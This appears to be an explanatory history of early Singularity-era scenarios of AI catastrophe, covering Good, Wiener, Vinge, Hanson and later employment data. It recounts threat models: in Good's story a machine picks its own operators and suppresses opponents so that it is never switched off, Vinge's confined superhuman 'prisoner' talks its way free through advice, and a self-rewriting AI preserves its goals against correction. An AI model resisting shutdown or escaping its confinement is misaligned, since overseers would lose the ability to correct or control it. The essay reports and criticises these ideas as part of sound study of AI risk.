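# Early scenarios of AI catastrophe in the Singularity debate: misspecified goals and societal upheaval

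## What the Singularity meant and who debated its dangers

Between about 1988 and 2008, a small group of computer scientists, philosophers, economists and novelists argued over how machines more intelligent than people might lead to disaster. They used the term Singularity for the point at which minds smarter than humans drive progress, ending the human era as we know it. Some of them pictured one powerful machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. Others pictured many competing people and machines bringing about war, mass unemployment or a slow loss of human control. Both pictures still shape the discussion of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

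The word "singularity" had an older and looser use. The mathematician John von Neumann, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recalled, described technology as "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intellect. The looser sense survived, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another central figure in the debate, later complained that the term had picked up "unsavory connotations" and that his own work had little to do with Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. He was concerned with superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

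### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Most of these writers took for granted the reasoning of I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. In his most famous line, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

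Good attached a condition to that line: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden (2023) includes the condition when quoting the passage in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, but writers often omit it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, ends the quotation just before the condition, which makes Good's promise seem unconditional. The condition is also strange, because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine that people want to control. Yet Good opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

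If people can build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine should achieve at least what they did, and probably more. This supports one step of improvement. A runaway also requires the later steps to succeed, and the definition doesn't establish whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good (1962) acknowledged this difficulty in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowing that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and calling it only "odds on" that there was none. In a note at the end of the essay, an associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

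The 1962 essay also describes a more concrete route to the explosion. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of "the baby Newton". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The argument depends mostly on the guess that, once researchers could build the equivalent of an ordinary infant, building a genius would cost little more. Good guessed the date would be 1978. He also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that its makers could let it improve itself instead.

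Good had described the explosion by 1959, six years before the 1965 paper that Burden credits with the first statement of the idea. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes a 1959 report in which Good said that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

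### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had meanwhile worked out why giving a machine the right aim might be hard. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer. The programmer could no longer foresee its play, even though no one would call the program more intelligent than the person who wrote it.

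Wiener saw the danger in machines' speed, because people may not understand how a machine reaches its decisions until long after it has finished the task. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he no longer senses the position of his body. Similarly, the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who can't tell when to stop it. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

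Wiener's gravest case was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, since they would probably wipe out humanity first, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener concluded more generally that when people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This rule applies to any process too fast and irrevocable to correct, even one that doesn't involve superintelligence.

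In 1951, Turing considered the idea that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, thought this safeguard too simple and told a short story to show why. In the story, the machine recommends who should operate it, picking older men who do not worry about losing their jobs, and suggests good pay for them. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if need be, imprisoned or executed. It never has to defend the switch by force because it has chosen the people who control it. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as we should with politicians.

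The story shows that access to the power supply offers little safety if the machine's motives are bad, but not that they would be bad. Good assumed that people would already be taking the machine's advice on appointments, and that the machine would have some reason to avoid a shutdown. Later writers defended the second assumption by arguing that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps achieve almost any other goal. Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

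### The forums and the people

That discussion came later. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that humanity had little choice but to build them, because a larger and more competent culture stands a better chance against plagues and asteroids. The Extropians mailing list opened three years later. Its subscribers were mostly enthusiastic about using technology to radically improve the human condition. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later developed in public came from discussions on the list. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser says this period ended in 1998, although a reader who copied the surviving archive found messages from 1996 and 1997 in it. Either way, claims about who first had which ideas in the early 1990s are hard to check.

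Yudkowsky later started SL4, a list for a narrower group of people who were already comfortable with the most extreme technological prospects. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much of the future a person can contemplate calmly. He also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000 according to pedrochaves's *History of AI Risk Thought*. The Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and later turned to studying the dangers of advanced AI.

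Seven writers recur in the debate.

| Writer | Background | Part in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Computer scientist and novelist | Popularised the Singularity with his 1993 essay |
| Robin Hanson | Researcher, later a professor of economics | Described an economy of copied human minds, and doubted that one machine would suddenly outrun the world |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught AI theorist | Argued that the first self-improving machine's goals could decide the future |
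| Nick Bostrom | Swedish philosopher, later at Oxford | Gave the debate its paperclip-making machine and much of its vocabulary |
| Bill Hibbard | Computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin | Proposed building machines that value human happiness |
| Bill Joy | Co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems | Called in 2000 for giving up some dangerous lines of research |
| Hugo de Garis | AI researcher who worked on "artificial brains" | Predicted a war between people over whether to build godlike machines |

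Some outsiders were sceptical. Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or even beyond it, and compared the expected Singularity to the Christian Rapture. Burden, who is sympathetic to the field, grants that the scepticism was reasonable. Up to the turn of the millennium, the field's writers had scenarios and arguments connecting the steps in them, but no formal theory or observations to support claims on such a scale.

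### Two families of catastrophe

The scenarios fall into two families, which differ in what has to go wrong.

In a catastrophe from a misspecified goal, a machine does harm by successfully pursuing a goal that differs from what its makers wanted. They may have given it that goal, or it may have learned it. The machine must also have enough power to do great damage, and people must fail to correct it in time. Wiener's bottle factory is a small-scale example. The Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and thought the danger came from indifference rather than malice, because a machine might use the scarce resources people need to survive for something else.

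Societal upheaval may lead to catastrophe even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. The harm comes from how people use the machines, or from the combined effect of their separate decisions. Governments may fight over the technology, employers may replace their workers faster than society can adapt, or a few people may use a new weapon. Institutions may also hand over one decision after another to machines until nobody can take them back.

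In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, described how the last of these possibilities could happen. A nation that pays for a superhuman machine will want its advice on major policy. Restricting the data the machine receives would make the advice worse, but lifting the restrictions would virtually surrender the country to the machine's judgment. Once some nations lift them, their rivals must do the same or accept domination. Cade expected this competition to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth, even if no machine had a faulty goal.

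The two families of scenarios differ in whether the harm would remain if every machine faithfully did what its owner wanted. The bankrupt bottle-maker would then be safe, but Cade's governments would still be in their trap.

This division is an analytic one, and the early writers did not fall into two camps. Good described both kinds of danger. Alongside his concern with motivation, he predicted in 1962 that the machines would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing cheap, efficient robots. He also feared that rival machines would come into conflict, and wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, the two might hold a summit conference and decide to merge. Some scenarios combine the two kinds of danger. In Wiener's nuclear example, a misspecified goal destroys the country, but only because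 military rivalry has led a government to let a machine make the decision. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, written for philanthropists long after these exchanges, still separates AI as a weapon or a "tool for social control" from a powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests.

### Hard and soft takeoff

The writers also disagreed about how quickly machines would go from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. In a hard takeoff this takes hours to months, and in a soft takeoff it takes years to decades. Neither term covers the time machines take to reach the human level. The explainer *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates this with an imagined history in which AI improves slowly for 45 years, is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and is far smarter than Einstein in 2066. It calls this a "moderate" takeoff and reserves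 "fast" for one that takes days or so. By the definitions above, even the moderate case is borderline hard.

Good's argument does not settle how long a takeoff would last. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. He imagined medicine making giant strides every month. Progress at that pace is compatible with a takeoff lasting several years.

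The speed of a takeoff affects which disasters are likely. In a hard takeoff, the first machine to pull ahead has no rival machine, and its makers may get no second chance to correct its goal. Yudkowsky added a reason to expect that the goal would then last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. By the same reasoning, a mind able to rewrite itself precisely should tend to keep its original motives. A soft takeoff gives people years to notice and repair a bad goal, but also years to compete, arm themselves and put one another out of work. Either kind of disaster could still happen at either speed. A government whose obedient machine suddenly outclassed all others could use it for conquest, and a badly chosen goal could do its damage over decades.

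## Vinge's 1993 essay: superhuman minds and the end of human control

Vinge expected a hard takeoff and thought people would lose control of events once it began. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. In its abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He thought prevention was hopeless but was less sure about guidance.

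### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to their computers that the combination would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

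All of these routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement in hardware over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that always stayed thirty years away, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

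Vinge knew that fast hardware does not by itself produce a mind. He expected the software to involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Nobody knew how much computing power the brain had, either. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might then never happen. Instead, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and people would live in a golden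 age that was also the end of progress.

Vinge thought progress would speed up enormously if superhuman minds arrived. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could do this far faster still, he argued, would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. It could also create even more intelligent minds in even less time, as Good had argued. Vinge thought the posthuman era might begin within a month or two of the first awakening, or even a day or two.

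The comparison gives a reason to expect faster thinking, but progress also depends on experiments. A chemist who reasons a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reaction. Vinge's timetable therefore requires the new minds to replace most experiments with simulations or carry them out much faster.

### Competition against bans and safety rules

Vinge did not believe that a ban would work. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work towards superhuman intelligence would continue. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which forbids them merely ensures that someone else gets them first. Cade had described a similar trap in 1966 for governments that let machines advise them, and Vinge applied the reasoning to building the machines.

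This argument works better for modest advances than for the final step. A country that bans better factory software will lose business to its neighbours, even if nobody behaves recklessly. But if a government believes that a superhuman machine will destroy everyone, including its makers, it gains nothing by finishing first. It will race only if it doubts the danger, expects to control its own machine, or thinks a rival's machine would be even worse. Vinge did not argue for any of these beliefs or consider whether governments could inspect one another's laboratories. Competitors making a series of modest advances might, however, take the final step before they recognise it. Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

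He also rejected two ways of making the machines safe after building them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over several such years, Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

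The prisoner in this story is only a fast human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. A strongly superhuman prisoner should be even harder to hold. But the story also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave. Readers assume that wish from their own experience, and Vinge gave no separate reason why a machine would have it. Good's story of the machine that chose its own operators also doesn't explain the machine's motive.

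The other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous models. The argument relies on people abandoning the rules for better performance, so it doesn't require the machine to have any particular goal or the rules to be badly written. Its strength depends on how much the rules reduce performance, which Vinge did not estimate. A buyer might accept a safe machine that is slightly worse, especially if the alternative is frightening, but a general losing a war probably would not.

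### Extinction, servitude and unemployment

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge wrote that the posthuman era might be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct. He cited Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. But Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and he asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. He thought a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers inside devices or as components of larger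 minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These creatures might not have human bodies, but they could be the closest thing left to humanity.

Vinge expected technological unemployment to come earlier, as a sign that the Singularity was approaching. He noted that programs for algebra and engineering design had already taken over much low-level drudgery. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, fulfilling old predictions of mass unemployment and leaving the truly productive jobs to a steadily smaller elite.

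None of these outcomes requires anyone to give a machine the wrong goal. The unemployed lose their jobs to machines that work as intended, and Drexler's governments get what they want. The extinction and servitude cases are harder to classify, because a machine that wipes out its makers is not obeying them. But Vinge did not attribute its behaviour to a mistake in its instructions. He thought that a mind so much more intelligent than people would not keep following their instructions, and that competition would lead people to build it anyway. In his account, the danger comes from the machine's greater power, so more careful programming would not remove it.

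Vinge had the same worry about people with enhanced minds. He had hoped that "intelligence amplification", using computers to strengthen human minds, would be safer than artificial intelligence. It might also be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and better tools for groups collaborating over networks. But one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. This possibility weakens his comparison with animals. People's treatment of weaker creatures shows how much the weak depend on the strong, but people's motives come from an evolutionary history that a machine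 need not share.

Vinge later put less weight on the comparison, and by 1996 he was suggesting bacteria and business corporations as better models for a posthuman world. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions, and when a company fails, its knowledge and most of its people usually carry on elsewhere. Competition between posthuman minds might be similar, with few deaths and much merging. He admitted this world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self. The 1993 essay has one hopeful principle, the "Meta-Golden Rule" that Vinge attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge found it wonderful but conceded that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain from following it.

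### The 1998 symposium

In the five years after the essay, people discussed the Singularity in thousands of conversations, but they mostly moved on before examining the idea properly. Hanson sought more focused criticism in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec and Drexler. Thirteen did, though none of those three. Vinge answered them, and in September 1998 the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians list.

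In his own comment, Hanson argued against the idea that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. He described an engineer who redesigns himself to be one per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again sooner. If each improvement is equally hard, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones should be harder. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades, but chip progress had not sped up, because the design tasks had become harder.

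Hanson also argued from economics that a faster or smarter workforce makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't necessarily make it keep growing faster. His examples show that better thinking can coexist with steady progress, which puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. The examples don't rule out an explosion, because students and factory workers cannot redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky replied on the list that once technology improves intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far the process has already gone. When the two men debated again in 2008, the central mathematical question was whether this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress.

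Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, was sure that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that a sudden jump to much greater intelligence would follow. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make anyone drastically smarter. In his view, a machine that thought faster would not help much unless it also had better ideas about intelligence. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

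He was even more sceptical that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible, because they first had to reorganise their work. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics, where a new mind could carry out its plans without waiting for human industry. Vinge still expected a very fast transition. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that superhuman minds would depend on everyone else for physical necessities, Vinge answered that they could plausibly have their own infrastructure before long.

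More's slower world might still be dangerous. In the email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. The result would be a "social shear", with some people pushing forward as fast as they could, others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, since there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. This answers Finney's point about the speed of growth but not his point about social strain, which could become much worse if the gap between those pushing forward and those hanging back grew. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on transhumanism, had suggested in his comment that trade and the sharing of knowledge might spread new technology quickly enough to keep that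 gap small. He pointed to mobile phones, which in Sweden had gone from a yuppie's toy to an ordinary possession in about a decade.

Sandberg also doubted that one group could use a new technology to dominate all others. He observed that the United States had been unable to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers later managed to discourage the spread of these weapons, which is some evidence against Vinge's claim that competition always defeats a ban. But nuclear weapons bring little economic benefit, whereas the automation Vinge had in mind would be profitable at every stage.

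Bostrom objected that people using the word "Singularity" combined three separate ideas: very rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and the impossibility of predicting what comes afterwards. He thought it unfortunate that some made unpredictability part of the definition, because it created "a mental block". It would also remove any reason to act, since nobody can try to improve a future they can know nothing about. Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Its makers should also be able to influence its values, which would largely determine what it did. But a serious mistake could give it values they did not intend. He imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, an example with no equivalent in Vinge's essay.

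Vinge gave some ground. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that more level-headed views had come to seem increasingly plausible to him. He agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" that they did. On the list he reduced his position to two claims. Continued technical progress would plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, and the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than any before it. Everything else was a scenario, and Finney and colleagues received his ranking of the scenarios, which he called foolish to bet on:

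1. A very hard takeoff in finely distributed systems, meaning networks of many small computing devices.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into one global organism.

The ranking makes the problem of control look different from the one Bostrom described, because a mind that emerges from a worldwide network has no single maker who could choose its values. Hanson was disappointed because he had expected a specific theory that critics could test. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions on how soon and how fast these changes would come but was not willing to defend them.

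Vinge thought a slow transition would be much safer, and hoped for one. His greatest fear about a fast transition was a hard takeoff during an arms race, which he described in his reply as one of the few really deadly developments. He pictured two countries with military programmes to build superhuman minds, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. As their spying improved, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took enormous risks. This scenario adds a mechanism for extinction to the competition in his 1993 essay, and again it doesn't depend on a faulty goal.

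### The dates and the jobs in 2026

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but that forecast concerned the "means" to create superhuman intelligence, which makes it hard to test. His more precise range ends in 2030. The human era did not end in the first two decades of that range, but superhuman intelligence that arrived by 2030 would still fall within it.

In his 1998 reply, Vinge also suggested how to tell whether failure through complexity, the scenario he ranked second, was coming true. If people kept writing software by strict engineering methods, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train large language models on vast amounts of text instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, which is closer to the second possibility. This makes failure through complexity look less likely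 than it did in 1998, but gives little indication of when the Singularity would arrive.

The forecast of unemployment is easier to check. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

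In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), the three economists reported that the gap had been 15% a year earlier. They suggested that the young might suffer first because language models are good at applying written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers rely more on what they have learned from practice. If this explanation is right, automation has reached entry-level jobs in some highly educated professions while leaving many less educated workers unaffected, whereas Vinge expected it to move steadily from the lowest jobs to the highest.

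The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains after they allow for remote work and rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was in wide use. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. The cause remains unclear, because hiring began to drop immediately, when few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT.

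Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in the summer of 2026. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Using the US government's monthly household survey, they found no spike compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates did not fare significantly worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

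These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital is no longer a potential addition to the count of programmers, but is not unemployed. The payroll figures fit this explanation. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. There may also be more than one cause. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to jobs that people can do remotely, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites other research in which the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring weakens once remote work is taken into account.

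Rost and Stephany also asked managers at 1,435 German firms what they expected over the next two years. On average, the managers thought AI would reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff, with a larger reduction for beginners. This contradicted the economists' prediction that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the machines. These are expectations, and the survey doesn't show how many jobs would go. Still, a decline at both levels would be closer to Vinge's forecast than anything in the American payroll data.

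In 1998 Vinge said the symptom he was looking for was "true, persistent technological unemployment", not just jobs moving to new sectors. This had not appeared by the summer of 2026, when young Americans were finding fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to AI but more in the others.

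## Hanson's 1994 scenario: an economy of copied minds

Vinge treated mass unemployment as a warning sign of the Singularity. A year after his essay, Robin Hanson described how wages could collapse even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and had just begun graduate study in economics. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to copy human minds before they learned to design artificial ones.

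An upload is a working copy of a particular human mind run on a computer. To make one, researchers would need to learn how each small part of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to its neighbours. They would then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run a model of the whole. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Because designing a mind from scratch requires far more understanding, he thought computers might match the power of the brain well before anyone could program them with human-level intelligence. Until someone could, uploads would be the only machines with the full abilities of a skilled worker.

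### Why wages would fall

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will have to start from scratch. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends on whether the copy could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, nobody needs to pay for the copy up front, because it can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She can keep agreeing to copies until the wages of contract lawyers have fallen to her minimum.

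Even if most uploads refused such offers, the result would be the same, as long as the few who accepted were too numerous to conspire to keep wages high. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs.

The figures in this example are illustrative and are not Hanson's. Suppose that a copy costs 80 dollars an hour to run, that the cost halves every two years, and that a person doing the same work earns 20 dollars an hour. After four years the copy costs 20 dollars an hour, the same as the person, and after eight years it costs 5. If copies do the work equally well, employers who use them can undercut competitors who still pay 20 dollars, so the wage falls to about 5. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year then earns 10,000 dollars instead of 40,000. Without savings, she loses the full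 30,000 dollars. To replace it with investment income, she would need savings of 600,000 dollars at a return of 5%, or 100,000 if the boom raised returns to 30%.

Hanson expected uploads to take over some jobs later than others. Early uploads would have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A thousand copies of one mind might also have too few different ideas for creative work. New workers in most jobs learn mainly by watching colleagues, which would slow the uploads at first. But if wages in a trade stayed high, lenders could pay for uploads to learn it, and each trained upload could be copied like any other software.

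### More minds, less for each

Wages have risen over the last few centuries because wealth has grown faster than the population. Human parents can't have children fast enough to reverse this. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or training, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them. Wealth per mind would then fall even as total wealth rose.

Hanson thought the number of copies would explode even though few of today's capable workers would agree to be copied for a life at subsistence level. The people who valued life even when it was hard would make more copies, and the copies would share their values. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. He also expected uploads to become less afraid of death. An upload that ended after a short task, while other copies lived on,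 might come to see this as no worse than forgetting a party after getting drunk. He thought uploads would keep some leisure and comfort, which make workers more productive, but lose the "frills" that don't.

Hanson (2016) developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for brain emulation). He estimated that once companies could choose from about 1,000 scanned people, and about as many useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. In a 2016 piece also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and takes Hanson to be hinting at the higher figure. A worker earning 50% above subsistence could spend a third of her income on something other than staying alive, while one earning 1% above it would have almost nothing to spare.

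### Machines that raise wages before they lower them

One objection to the wage argument is that people have feared for two centuries that machines would make workers poorer, yet wages have risen. Hanson replied in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* with a model in which the same assumptions produce both the past rise and a future fall. Machines complement human labour when they do one job well and so make the remaining jobs more valuable, but they substitute for it when they take over a job that people do. For example, better carriages made horses more useful before cars replaced them.

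The simplest version is a standard growth equation, Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ. Output (Y) depends on general technology (A), labour (L), ordinary computers (M) and all other capital (K), which includes factories and education. Labour is the sum of human workers and any machines able to replace them. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years.

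While machines that can replace people cost too much, growth comes from technology (1%), population (0.25 × 1.5%) and cheaper computers (0.02 × 35%). These add up to about 2.1% a year, and reinvesting part of the extra output in new capital raises growth to 4.3%. Once machines can replace people at a profit, the whole labour share of 0.25 depends on the price of computers instead of the birth rate. Cheaper computers then contribute 0.27 × 35%, and after reinvestment the economy grows by 45% a year. Investors keep building machine workers until these earn no more than other computers, so wages fall along with computer prices.

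| Case | Growth a year | Output doubles in | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only complement people | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise with output per person |
| Machines can replace any worker | 45% | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| People keep a small set of jobs | About 31% | 27 months | Rise with output per person |

The third case applies if customers insist on human service, perhaps for status, and human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05. A small protected sector slows growth only moderately but makes wages rise instead of fall. The forecast of falling wages therefore holds only if there is almost no work that people will pay only a human to do. Hanson also left out new kinds of jobs. Later economists are less certain than he was about wages. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, finds that full automation of production reliably raises growth and lowers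 labour's share of income. Wages may rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output.

The growth figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions too. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to under six months. If technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human labour exponent slightly, from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Hanson called his main estimates conservative, but the model also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are available instantly, both of which make growth faster. He answered doubts about growth this fast with a projection from past growth, whose median forecast was a jump to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025. No such jump had happened by 2026, though he had said the date was very uncertain.

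In *The Age of Em*, Hanson shortened the doubling time to a few weeks, partly because factories can already make their own mass in machines within a few months. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling was an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacked extraordinary evidence. Judging by the factory figure, machinery could multiply this fast if mines, power stations, building sites and everything else kept up, but the slowest of these would set the pace.

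### How suddenly it would come

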